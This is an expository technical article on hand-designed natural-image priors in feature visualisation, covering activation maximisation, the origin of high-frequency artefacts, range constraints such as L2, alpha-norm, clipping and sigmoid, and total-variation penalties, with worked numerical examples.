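# Hand-designed natural-image priors in feature visualisation

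## What feature visualisation is and why it needs a prior

Feature visualisation is a way to find out what a part of a trained vision network responds to. A program synthesises an image that makes that part respond strongly, and a person looks at the image. The network is usually an image classifier, a long chain of arithmetic operations that turns a picture's pixel values into a score for each class on a fixed list ("bell pepper", "volcano", "gorilla"). Training adjusts millions of numbers in the chain, called weights, until the scores are mostly right. Nobody chooses what the intermediate results represent, so researchers have to work that out after training.

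Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent introduced the basic procedure in 2009 and called it activation maximisation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. They believed they were the first to do so.

Without some constraint, the search tends to return something close to coloured static, which the network scores very highly but in which people can make out little or nothing. The usual remedy is to build in a prior, an assumption about which images are plausible. A hand-designed prior is a simple rule that someone has written down, for instance that neighbouring pixels should be similar or that pixel values should stay within bounds. The penalty, limit or procedure that enforces the rule is called a regulariser.

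### The objective

The unit, meaning the part of the network under study, can be a neuron, a channel, a class score or a direction in activation space. Each layer of a convolutional network slides a set of small filters across the previous layer's output. One filter's responses at all positions form a grid called a channel, and each entry in the grid is a neuron. Class scores are the units at the network's output. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), worked mostly with channels, and found that random directions often look interpretable too, though less often than single neurons do. Some recent work takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations through a dictionary of learned features. *SALVE* (2025) visualises such features, and *Deep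 Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does so inside a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

An input image $x$ gives any unit one number, its activation $a(x)$. For a class, that number can be either a raw score (logit) or a probability. Classifiers usually end with a softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit, because a search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of all the other classes. When they maximised the probability instead, the pictures were poorer, and *Feature Visualization* reports the same experience.

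The search itself is gradient ascent. It starts from an image of random noise, $x_0$. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the derivatives for training a network, also supplies the derivative of $a(x)$ with respect to every pixel value, that is, how much the activation would change if that value rose slightly. The program moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps, and repeats:

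$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The step size $\epsilon$ is a matter of trial and error. With a prior, the search looks instead for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where $R(x)$ is large for implausible images and $\lambda$ is a rate of exchange: how much activation a change must bring in to justify one more unit of penalty. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of squared pixel values for $R$, measured from the average training image.

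Papers differ in whether they weight the penalty or the loss. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, minimise the penalties plus $C$ times a loss. Dividing through by $C$ shows that $\lambda = 1/C$, so a large $C$ means a weak prior. Some regularisers have no formula $R$. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, alternate each gradient step with an operation, such as a slight blur, that makes the image a little more regular.

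### A run without a prior

The failure is easy to reproduce with $\lambda = 0$. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows a run that maximises the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a standard ImageNet classifier. The run starts from a random image and follows the gradient until the output is high and the network classifies the image as a bell pepper. To a person, the result still looks like fine-grained, unnaturally coloured noise.

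Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of a class probability until the network's confidence reached 99.99 per cent. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable because the search had maximised an objective that did not reward looking like a photograph. Adding a penalty made the images easier to recognise and slightly lowered the confidence.

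*Feature Visualization* reports that carefully tuning the step size does not help. A long enough run brings out some of what the neuron detects, but the noise still dominates. According to Yosinski and colleagues, such images contain extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns (fine detail, where brightness or colour changes rapidly across the image), and copies of a common motif with no overall arrangement. A range constraint addresses the extreme values and a smoothness penalty addresses the fine patterns, but neither does much about the scattered copies.

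The problem persists in newer networks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) and *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) describe high-frequency artefacts from unconstrained maximisation. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes them for directions that stand for a named concept, such as "car" or "pool table".

### Where the high frequencies come from

Part of the explanation is that the space of possible images is so large. The network that Yosinski and colleagues studied takes images 227 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so each image is 154,587 numbers. At 256 levels each, there are about $10^{372{,}000}$ such images, and the ImageNet training set holds about 1.3 million. A classifier learns boundaries between classes from those training images, and its behaviour in the rest of the space is left more or less to chance. In their 2014 paper,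 Nguyen and colleagues give as their leading hypothesis that the region a classifier assigns to a class may be much larger than the area occupied by that class's training images, so that an image deep inside the region gets high confidence however far it is from any photograph.

High dimension also makes large activations easy to produce. Over a short distance, $a(x)$ behaves roughly like a weighted sum, $w \cdot x + b$. If every pixel value shifts by a small amount $\delta$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the activation rises by $\delta \sum_i |w_i|$. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though no value moves by more than $\delta$. If the weights average 0.01 in size, a shift of one grey level across 154,587 values adds about 1,546 to the activation. The pattern of shifts is just the signs of the weights, and it need not resemble anything.

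Adversarial examples, which are photographs altered slightly so that a network mislabels them, rely on the same property. In one well-known case, a network labelled an imperceptibly altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich". The method is much the same as in feature visualisation, pushing an image along a gradient, but it starts from a photograph instead of noise. Most writers on feature visualisation therefore treat the static and the adversarial perturbation as closely related.

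None of this explains why the patterns are *fine* and not merely strange. For that one has to look at how networks shrink an image as it passes through. A common way is convolution with a stride of 2, in which the filter moves two pixels at a time. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give an example small enough to do by hand. Take a 16×16 image of ones and the 2×2 filter

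$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

apply it with stride 2, and add up the outputs. The filter's positions tile the image without overlapping, so each pixel meets exactly one weight. The gradient is therefore +1 at three pixels of every 2×2 block and −1 at the fourth, a pattern that repeats every two pixels, which is as fine as a pixel grid can hold. The sum is linear, so the gradient is also the same at every step. After 50 steps of size 0.1, gradient ascent has pushed three pixels in each block up by 5 and the fourth down by 5.

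*Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) gives the general reason. The backward pass through a strided convolution is a transposed convolution, an upsampling operation that also leaves checkerboards when networks use it in the forward direction. ResNet34 and ResNet50, two widely used classifiers, are an extreme case. Both contain 1×1 filters with stride 2, and *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that only a quarter of the input positions receive any gradient through such a layer. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, has a similar effect because its backward pass sends the whole gradient to the position that held the maximum and none to its neighbours.

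*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023), a study of heat maps that show which pixels drive a network's decision, measured the share of high frequencies in the gradient of a ResNet50. The share jumped at each max-pooling stage, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling produced a clearly different curve. An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same jumps, so at least some of the fine pattern comes from the network's construction, regardless of what it has learned. However, the measurement covers gradients taken at photographs, not the accumulated result of hundreds of ascent steps.

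Yosinski and colleagues had earlier proposed a cause that does depend on training. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters tuned to the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90 on ImageNet photographs, against 5.4 for the five tuned to the highest, a factor of 17. A later unit that uses both kinds needs larger weights on the high-frequency filters, and during backpropagation those weights amplify fine changes to the image. They offered this as a tentative hypothesis. It cannot explain the effect in the untrained ResNet50, but it could well add to the effect in a trained network. *Feature Visualization* describes strides and pooling as an important part of the cause and acknowledges that the rest is not fully understood.

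### What photographs have in common

A prior has to be based on some fact about images. One simple fact is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have nearly the same value, because most of a photograph is sky, skin, wall or some other surface that changes slowly. In terms of frequency, this means that if you split a photograph into waves of different fineness, the coarse ones carry far more energy than the fine ones. The usual shorthand for this is a $1/f$ spectrum, where $f$ is spatial frequency.

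Natural images have structure that the spectrum doesn't capture. Random noise filtered so that its spectrum falls at the same rate as a photograph's looks like cloud, because it has no edges. In a photograph, the difference between neighbouring pixels is close to zero almost everywhere and large in the few places where one object stops and another starts. An image without any strong edges is therefore implausible, and a smoothness penalty that doesn't distinguish edges from noise will remove both.

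Pixel values also have limits, typically 0 to 255 in a camera file, but gradient ascent on real numbers can go past them. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that in networks without normalisation layers, activations grow in proportion to the contrast of the image. An unbounded search can then keep raising the activation by increasing the contrast, without changing what the picture shows.

Static breaks most of these regularities at once, which is why rules as crude as "be smooth" and "stay in range" help so much. Because they are so crude, these rules also contain no information about particular objects, so if a pepper appears in the result, its shape and colour must come from the network. Yosinski and colleagues similarly observe that their beetle images have coherent structure spanning more than 100 pixels, although the regularisers they used act on single pixels or small neighbourhoods.

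Some methods copy the statistics of photographs more directly. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes one of these, MaCo, as probably the latest addition. MaCo fixes the strength of each frequency at its average over a dataset and optimises only the phases, which determine where the waves line up.

### The penalty as a probability

Maximising $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as maximising its exponential, which splits into two factors:

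$$e^{a(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

The right-hand factor ranks images by plausibility, without involving the network. It acts as a probability density $p(x)$ that hasn't been scaled to integrate to one over all images. The missing constant is the same for every $x$, so it doesn't affect the search. If the activation is the log-probability of a label, $\log p(y \mid x)$, the objective becomes $\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$ plus a constant, and by Bayes' rule its maximum is the most probable image given the label.

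In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues use this reading to describe the older methods in the same terms. Using no penalty is equivalent to a uniform $p(x)$, under which static is as likely as any photograph. The squared penalty of Simonyan and colleagues is equivalent to a Gaussian centred on the average image, and with $R(x) = \lVert x \rVert^2$ each pixel value has variance $1/(2\lambda)$.

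A random draw from that Gaussian looks like static. The squared penalty limits the size of pixel values but does not depend on their arrangement, so it shrinks coarse and fine patterns by the same proportion. According to the survey, researchers adopted the penalty to avoid high-frequency images, but on this reading it cannot selectively suppress them. That fits the assessment of Yosinski and colleagues, who call the images it produced only slightly discernible.

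A penalty on neighbouring differences has the opposite weakness. Adding the same constant to every pixel leaves the differences unchanged, so a grey image and an extremely bright one are equally plausible under the penalty. If pixel values are unbounded, $e^{-\lambda R}$ also has an infinite integral, so it can't be normalised into a probability distribution without a constraint on their range.

The reading has limits. A raw class score is not a log-probability, and the survey acknowledges that its gradient is not quite the right term, though it works well in practice. The value of $\lambda$ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of a unit's activations. If one unit's activations are ten times the size of another's, it needs ten times the $\lambda$ for the same balance. The search also returns the single *most* probable image, which need not be typical. Under a smoothness penalty alone,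 the most probable image is blank. Any region of the picture that hardly affects the activation will therefore drift towards blankness, so a plain background in a visualisation is weak evidence that the unit prefers plain backgrounds.

### From no prior to real photographs

Instead of synthesising an image, one can search a collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most. These dataset examples are the strongest prior because they allow only real photographs. *Feature Visualization* places every method on a scale from no regularisation to dataset examples. Penalties on high frequencies are towards the weak end, as are small shifts or rotations of the image between steps. Learned priors, which use a model trained on images to determine what is plausible, are towards the strong end.

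Moving along the scale replaces one kind of error with another. A photograph contains many things, so if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we cannot tell from that image alone whether the bird or the branch is responsible. More photographs will not help if birds and branches always occur together in the collection. A synthesised image can separate the two, because the search does not favour adding a branch unless it raises the activation. But the weaker the prior, the further the result may be from any image the network will process in use.

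Dataset examples can also be too narrow. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel in the fifth layer of their network for which the nine photographs that activated it most were all of dog faces. When they tested it live, it also responded to flowers on a blanket. Their synthesised images, made with hand-designed regularisers, partly showed the flowers, which appeared in none of the nine photographs. They picked this one channel to make the point, so it shows that synthesis can reveal something photographs miss, but not how often that happens. Photographs can also show things that synthesis misses. Gradient ascent usually produces one extreme example, while a collection of photographs can include moderate responses and several different kinds of thing that activate the unit.

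### Activation maximisation and inversion

Much of the evidence about hand-designed priors comes from a neighbouring task. In inversion the researcher feeds a photograph $x_0$ to the network, records the representation $\Phi(x_0)$ at some layer, and then searches from noise for an image whose representation matches. Mahendran and Vedaldi treat both tasks in one framework with the same regularisers and change only the loss. For inversion it is the relative squared distance

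$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2}$$

and for activation maximisation it is minus the activation of the chosen unit, up to a scaling constant.

Changing the loss changes what a good result can show. In inversion, the distance cannot fall below zero, and a researcher can compare the reconstruction with the original photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi warn against wanting a perfect copy, though, since the purpose is to find which differences the representation ignores. Activation maximisation has no original to compare with, and often has no natural stopping point.

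Inversion also constrains the image far more tightly than activation maximisation does. The image must match thousands of numbers at once in the early layers, and still 1,000 at the output of VGG-M, one of the inverted classifiers. Activation maximisation only tries to make one number large, so everything else about the picture depends on the prior and the starting noise. A smoothness penalty that gives faithful reconstructions in inversion can fill in small amounts of missing detail. In activation maximisation most of the image is undetermined, so success in inversion is only modest evidence that the same penalty can be trusted there.

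## Keeping pixel values in range

A range constraint, the simplest of the hand-designed priors, restricts pixel values through either a hard limit or a penalty that grows with them. Without it, many searches have no end point. Its exact form also determines much of the contrast and colour in the finished picture.

### Why the objective has no maximum

Take a network built only from weighted sums, max-pooling and ReLUs. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If every input value doubles, each weighted sum in the first layer doubles, and so does whatever comes out of the ReLU or the pooling step. The same thing happens in the next layer, and so on up to the unit. For any positive number $c$,

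$$a(cx) = c \, a(x)$$

If some image gives an activation of 5, the same image at a thousand times the contrast gives 5,000, so there is no largest value to find. (The input $x$ is normally the picture minus the average training image, so multiplying it raises the contrast around that average.)

Real networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each weighted sum. Biases break the exact proportionality but don't cap the activation. Factoring $c$ out of every layer shows that the activation for $cx$ is $c$ times the activation for $x$ in a copy of the network with every bias divided by $c$. As $c$ grows, these divided biases shrink towards zero, so scaling up any image with a positive activation in the bias-free network raises the unit's activation without limit. VGG-VD-16, a widely used classifier with no normalisation layers, is a network of this kind.

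The proportional rule can be a poor description within the range of real photographs. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the pixel intensities of photographs from zero up to their true values and recorded an Inception network's class score along the way. For most images the score flattened at about a fifth of full intensity. The softmax output cannot exceed one, which could explain some of this, but the score also flattened for images whose final score was well below one. However, the experiment stopped at full intensity, and an unbounded search goes far beyond it.

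### What normalisation layers change

A normalisation layer divides activations by a measure of the size of nearby activations. AlexNet, the network on which CaffeNet is modelled, has such layers, and so does VGG-M. Ideally, the division cancels the scale of the image completely, so that $a(cx) = a(x)$. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe networks with normalisation layers this way, and they want a bound for these networks too. Raising the contrast no longer raises the activation, but the contrast is still undetermined, because faint and glaring versions of the same picture get the same score.

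The search also still drifts outwards. If $a$ does not change when $x$ is rescaled, its gradient $g$ must be perpendicular to $x$, and by Pythagoras

$$\lVert x + \epsilon g \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + \epsilon^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

so every step of plain gradient ascent makes the image a little larger. The drift slows down over time because the gradient shrinks as the image grows.

The cancellation is only approximate in practice. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, point out that the biases in the first few layers suit a "natural" working range of inputs, so scale matters there. Their remedy is to search over an image $x$ of roughly unit length and feed the network $\sigma x$, where $\sigma$ is the average length of a natural image in a training set. ("Length" here is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared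 pixel values.)

Batch normalisation, which the ResNets use, doesn't limit how large an activation can grow. During training it normalises with statistics of the current batch of images, but afterwards it uses stored constants, so in feature visualisation it acts as a fixed weight and bias.

### Limiting the total

The oldest solution is to fix the length of the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, looked for

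$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} a(x)$$

They worked with small networks trained on 28×28 images of handwritten digits and on 12×12 patches of natural images. After each gradient step, they rescaled the image to the average length of the examples in the dataset. For a first-layer unit, whose input is a weighted sum of the pixels, the best image is known to be proportional to the weights. The method therefore reproduces the filter that researchers already used to look at, and extends the same kind of picture to deeper layers. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) includes the constraint in its definition of a visualisation, fixing the length at one to stop the input from growing without bound.

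Fixing the length of the image vector does not keep individual pixels within the range of a real image. Erhan and colleagues tried restricting pixels in the digit images to values between 0 and 1 but got worse results, probably because a filter needs negative values. They accepted out-of-range pixels because they wanted a filter-like pattern and saw no need for it to be a valid input image.

Simonyan and colleagues used a squared penalty, $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, usually called the L2 penalty, which discourages long image vectors instead of fixing their length. They started the search from the zero image and added the average training image back at the end.

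In a ReLU network without biases, the L2 penalty and the fixed length give the same picture. If the image is $x = su$, where $u$ has length one and $s$ is the contrast, the objective is $s\,a(u) - \lambda s^2$. The best contrast is $s = a(u)/2\lambda$, which gives an objective of $a(u)^2/4\lambda$. The best $u$ is therefore the one with the highest activation at fixed length, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Halving $\lambda$ only doubles the contrast. With biases, the equivalence no longer holds, because changing the contrast can switch ReLUs on or off and so alter what the picture contains.

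Many programs implement the L2 penalty as decay: after each step they multiply the image by $1 - \theta$ for some small $\theta$. One gradient step of size $\epsilon$ on the penalty multiplies the image by $1 - 2\epsilon\lambda$, so the two are equivalent when $\theta = 2\epsilon\lambda$. In their 2014 paper, Nguyen and colleagues kept the decay fixed while lowering the step size, and noted that this made the regularisation much stronger. This happens because halving $\epsilon$ at a fixed $\theta$ doubles $\lambda$.

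Yosinski and colleagues used decay to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, and found that too much of it makes the optimisation fail. Some arithmetic helps here. If the gradient $g$ stayed constant, the image would settle at

$$x = \frac{1-\theta}{\theta} \, \epsilon g$$

The image can accumulate about 10,000 steps' worth of gradient with $\theta = 0.0001$, but only 2.3 steps' worth with $\theta = 0.3$. At the higher value, it stays close to the average image and loses earlier progress almost at once. Yosinski and colleagues used both values, in different combinations with other regularisers.

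Decay and a fixed image length are both fairly weak protections against extreme pixels, because they limit a total across all pixels rather than each pixel's value. A 28×28 image has 784 pixels, and $\sqrt{784} = 28$, so with a fixed length, one pixel could reach 28 times the value each would have if all were equal in magnitude. The L2 penalty is the same for a single pixel at 10 as for a hundred pixels at 1.

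### A steeper penalty and a hard limit

In their 2014 paper Mahendran and Vedaldi raised the exponent. Their penalty is the α-norm

$$R_\alpha(x) = \sum_i |x_i|^\alpha$$

with $\alpha = 6$, where $x$ is again the image minus its mean. A single pixel at 10 now costs as much as a million pixels at 1. The penalty behaves like a soft wall. If $B$ is the intended size of a pixel value and a pixel at $B$ costs one unit, then a pixel at half of $B$ costs 1/64 of a unit and a pixel at twice $B$ costs 64. Values well inside the range are almost free, whereas the L2 penalty pulls on a pixel in proportion to its size wherever it is.

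The 2014 version added up the penalty separately for the red, green and blue channels. Two years later Mahendran and Vedaldi changed it to depend on the length of each pixel's colour vector:

$$N_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{HWB^\alpha} \sum_{\text{pixels}} \left( x_R^2 + x_G^2 + x_B^2 \right)^{\alpha/2}$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width, and $B = 80$ is the typical length of a colour vector. They chose this form because the separate version treats some directions in colour space differently from others and might slightly bias the colours. They don't measure the bias, but its direction can be calculated. Under the separate version, a colour vector of length $r$ that lies entirely in the red channel has a penalty of $r^6$. If the same length is spread equally over the three channels, the penalty is $3(r/\sqrt{3})^6 = r^6/9$. The separate version therefore favours moving all three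 channels equally over moving one alone.

The 2016 method also sets a hard limit. No colour vector may be longer than $B_+ = 2B = 160$, and the program moves the image back into the permitted region after every step. (The definition limits the length of the colour vector, but the description of the algorithm gives the permitted region as the interval from $-B_+$ to $B_+$, which for separate channels would allow lengths up to 277. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose.)

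Mahendran and Vedaldi report that the soft penalty is still useful alongside a hard limit, because with the hard limit alone, pixels tended to saturate, meaning that they ended up at the limit. They give no figures for this practical observation, but there is a good reason to expect it. The hard limit does not penalise larger values below it, so a pixel keeps moving towards the limit as long as its gradient keeps the same sign, however small that gradient is. A pixel that barely affects the unit takes longer to reach the limit, but ends up as intense as one that affects the unit strongly.

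### Clipping and the sigmoid

Clipping is the simplest way to impose a hard limit. After each step, the program replaces any value above the maximum with the maximum and any value below the minimum with the minimum. If each channel has its own limits, the permitted region is a box. Yosinski and colleagues instead use "clipping" to mean setting pixels with small values or small effects to zero.

Clipping each colour channel separately can change the hue. Suppose a pixel's deviation from the average is 240 in red, 120 in green and 0 in blue, and the limit is 160. Clipping gives 160, 120 and 0, so the ratio of red to green falls from 2:1 to 4:3 and the colour moves towards yellow. Scaling the whole colour vector down to length 160 gives about 143, 72 and 0, which keeps the ratio.

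The effect of clipping also depends on where the program applies it. If the program clips the stored image after each step, a pixel at the limit can move back into the range as soon as its gradient reverses. If it clips only the copy that goes into the network, the activation's gradient is zero for any pixel outside the range, so maximising the activation no longer changes that pixel.

A sigmoid avoids the sharp edge. The program searches over unrestricted numbers $z$ and computes each pixel value as

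$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. Lucent, a software library for feature visualisation, uses a sigmoid in this way to produce valid colours. So does *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020), which tries to recover from a finished visualisation the objective that produced it. That study compared plain pixels with Fourier coordinates followed by a sigmoid. The look of the images changed notably, but the accuracy of the recovered objectives did not. The comparison changes the coordinates and the range constraint together, so it cannot isolate the sigmoid. It does suggest that an image can carry much the same information about its unit while looking quite different.

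The sigmoid $x = \sigma(z)$ changes how quickly pixels approach the limits, but not the limits themselves. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is the gradient with respect to $x$ multiplied by $x(1-x)$, which is 0.25 at mid-grey and about 0.01 at $x = 0.99$. If the gradient for a pixel never changes sign, $z$ keeps moving in the same direction and $x$ approaches 0 or 1, much as it would reach the limit under a box constraint. How saturated the image looks therefore depends on when the optimisation stops.

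### The same unit under three constraints

An example with only two pixels shows how much the constraint matters. Let the unit be linear, with a weight of 32 on the first pixel and 1 on the second:

$$a(x) = 32x_1 + x_2$$

Under a penalty $\lambda \sum_i |x_i|^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$, each pixel can be solved separately. For a positive weight $w$, the objective $wx - \lambda x^\alpha$ is highest where its derivative is zero:

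$$w = \alpha \lambda x^{\alpha - 1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \left( \frac{w}{\alpha\lambda} \right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Each pixel's value is proportional to its weight raised to the power $1/(\alpha-1)$. Suppose two pixels have weights in the ratio 32 to 1. For the L2 penalty, $\alpha = 2$ and the power is 1, so the pixel values have the same ratio. For $\alpha = 6$ the power is 1/5, and since $32^{1/5} = 2$, the ratio falls to 2 to 1. As $\alpha$ grows, the power approaches zero and the penalty approaches a hard box constraint, which puts both pixels at the limit. The strength $\lambda$ cancels out of the ratio, so changing it cannot make one penalty produce another's ratio.

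| Constraint | Best value for weight $w$ | First pixel : second pixel | Activation if the first pixel is at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | $w/2\lambda$ | 32 : 1 | 32.03 |
| Per-pixel penalty, α = 6 | $(w/6\lambda)^{1/5}$ | 2 : 1 | 32.5 |
| Hard box | the limit | 1 : 1 | 33 |

The last column compares the three pictures at equal peak intensity. The second pixel goes from nearly invisible to full strength, while the activation rises by only 3 per cent. A high activation is therefore very weak evidence of which picture best describes the unit.

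With a sigmoid, the ratio between the two pixels' distances from mid-grey falls from 32 to 1 towards 1 to 1 over a single run, if the run starts at mid-grey and takes small steps of plain gradient ascent. The ratio is about 7.5 to 1 when the first pixel is at 0.962 and the second at 0.562, and 1.4 to 1 when they are at 0.997 and 0.866. An optimiser that scales each variable's steps by the recent size of its gradients would even out the two pixels sooner. *Feature Visualization* used such an optimiser, Adam, but applied it to Fourier coordinates rather than separate pixels.

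### Contrast and colour in published pictures

Deep networks are nonlinear, but when the search converges under a range penalty alone, the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel must still balance the derivative of the penalty. The same formula therefore holds, with $w$ replaced by the gradient of the activation at the final image. A smoothness penalty complicates this balance because the penalty on each pixel also depends on its neighbours.

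Under $\alpha = 6$, a thousandfold difference in gradient becomes only a fourfold difference in pixel value. The resulting pictures tend to look evenly filled, and a bold background pattern may have very little influence on the unit. The L2 penalty keeps pixel values proportional to the gradient but can lose weak features. If the strongest pixel is 127 grey levels from the average, a pixel with less than 1/127 of its gradient differs from the average by less than one level. Both kinds of picture are valid, but contrast is not comparable between papers that used different constraints, and it cannot be read as importance without knowing the exponent.

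Colour is affected even more when the constraint treats channels separately. Suppose a unit's weights at some pixel are 32 for red and 1 each for green and blue, which is nearly a pure preference for red. The L2 penalty displays it as red. A separate penalty with $\alpha = 6$ gives 2:1:1, a much paler tint, and a box gives 1:1:1, which adds no hue. The joint penalty preserves hue because its best colour vector points in the same direction as the weights. Only the vector's length follows the compressed rule, so differences in intensity still shrink. A box has the opposite effect on colour when the weights have mixed signs. If green and blue have weights of −1, all three channels go to their limits and the result is the most vivid red available, even if the preference for red was slight. Garish colours in a clipped visualisation are therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to garish colours.

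When a prior treats all colour channels equally, the remaining colour is easier to attribute to the network. Some of Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions from deep layers contain large green regions. They think the green probably comes from the networks themselves, since their prior applies equally to all colour channels. This equal treatment means the penalty doesn't favour green. It doesn't show that the network uses the green, because the penalties can still affect how intense a weak colour signal becomes and how far it spreads.

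## Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels

A range constraint ignores how pixels are arranged, so to suppress static a regulariser also has to compare pixels with their neighbours. A common choice is a penalty on total variation (TV), the summed size of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Rudin, Osher and Fatemi introduced it in 1992 for restoring images, and in 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi used it to invert neural networks. It is still used, for example in *SALVE*, which combines a TV penalty with an L2 penalty and random transformations of the image.

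### The formula

In the version that Mahendran and Vedaldi published in 2016, the penalty is

$$R_{TV^\beta}(x) = \frac{1}{HWV^\beta} \sum_{v,u,k} \Big[ (x_{v,u+1,k} - x_{v,u,k})^2 + (x_{v+1,u,k} - x_{v,u,k})^2 \Big]^{\beta/2}$$

Here $v$ indexes the rows, $u$ the columns and $k$ the colour channels. The square brackets contain the squared difference between a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, plus the squared difference between the pixel and the neighbour below. By Pythagoras, the square root of this sum is the steepness of the brightness slope at that pixel, so the bracket with its exponent is the steepness to the power $\beta$. Dividing by the height $H$ and width $W$ stops the penalty from growing with image size. $V$ is a typical steepness, which Mahendran and Vedaldi set to about 12 grey levels per pixel.

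Some programs add up the absolute horizontal and vertical differences instead, as *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* does. This penalises diagonal edges more heavily. An edge of length $L$ at 45 degrees crosses $L/\sqrt{2}$ rows and $L/\sqrt{2}$ columns, so it adds $\sqrt{2}L$ to the penalty, 41 per cent more than a horizontal or vertical edge of the same length and contrast.

The formula also treats the colour channels separately, which matters at $\beta = 1$ but not at $\beta = 2$, where the squares add up to the same total either way. At $\beta = 1$, a colour change of size $r$ adds $r$ to the penalty if it lies entirely in the red channel, and $3 \times r/\sqrt{3} = \sqrt{3}\,r$ if all three channels share it equally. The penalty for a grey edge is therefore 73 per cent higher than for a pure red edge of the same size, which slightly favours coloured edges for reasons unrelated to the network.

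### Sharp and gradual edges

The exponent $\beta$ determines whether a sharp edge is penalised more than a gradual one. For example, the brightness along a row of pixels could rise by one unit in a single jump between two adjacent pixels, or in ten steps of 0.1. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is 1 for the jump and $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ for the gradual rise. At $\beta = 2$ the penalty for the jump is still 1, but the penalty for the gradual rise is only $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$. In general, a one-unit rise in $n$ equal steps has a penalty of $n^{1-\beta}$.

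| Exponent β | Rise in one step | Rise over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 |

At $\beta = 1$, the penalty is the same for a sharp edge as for a gradual one, so only the activation determines which the search favours. At $\beta = 2$, the penalty is ten times as large for the sharp edge as for the gradual one, and the search will blur the edge unless sharpness increases the activation enough to make up the difference.

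In two dimensions, the penalty for an edge at $\beta = 1$ is its height multiplied by its length. The penalty therefore favours images made up of flat patches with short outlines. Photographs of large, plain objects roughly fit this description, but photographs of grass or fur fit it poorly.

Only the $\beta = 1$ version is strictly total variation. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the name for $\beta = 2$ in 2014, but corrected this in a footnote two years later and called that version the quadratic norm. The exponent matters when comparing pictures from papers that mention a "TV penalty", because the two versions affect edges quite differently.

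### Spikes

So far $\beta = 1$ looks like the better choice. However, when Mahendran and Vedaldi used it to invert an early layer of a network, the reconstructions contained "spikes", isolated pixels that differed sharply from their surroundings. They attribute the spikes to subsampling, including in max-pooling. If the loss depends on only some of the pixels, the penalty alone determines the values of the pixels in between.

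A small example shows why this produces spikes. Suppose the loss requires one pixel to be 10 levels brighter than a flat background, and is indifferent to the pixels around it. Let $s$ be the brightness of its four nearest neighbours, relative to the background. The bright pixel has four sides, each with a difference of $10 - s$. The neighbours have twelve outer sides between them, each with a difference of $s$. Counting the cost of each side separately, to keep the arithmetic simple, gives

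$$4(10 - s)^\beta + 12 s^\beta$$

At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is $40 + 8s$, which is lowest at $s = 0$, a single bright pixel on a flat background. At $\beta = 2$ the penalty is lowest at $s = 2.5$, which gives a soft bump with a penalty of 300, compared with 400 for the single bright pixel. Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise explain, in general terms, that at $\beta = 1$ a sharp change is penalised no more than a gradual one, so the arrangement with the lowest penalty packs the change into the shortest possible outline.

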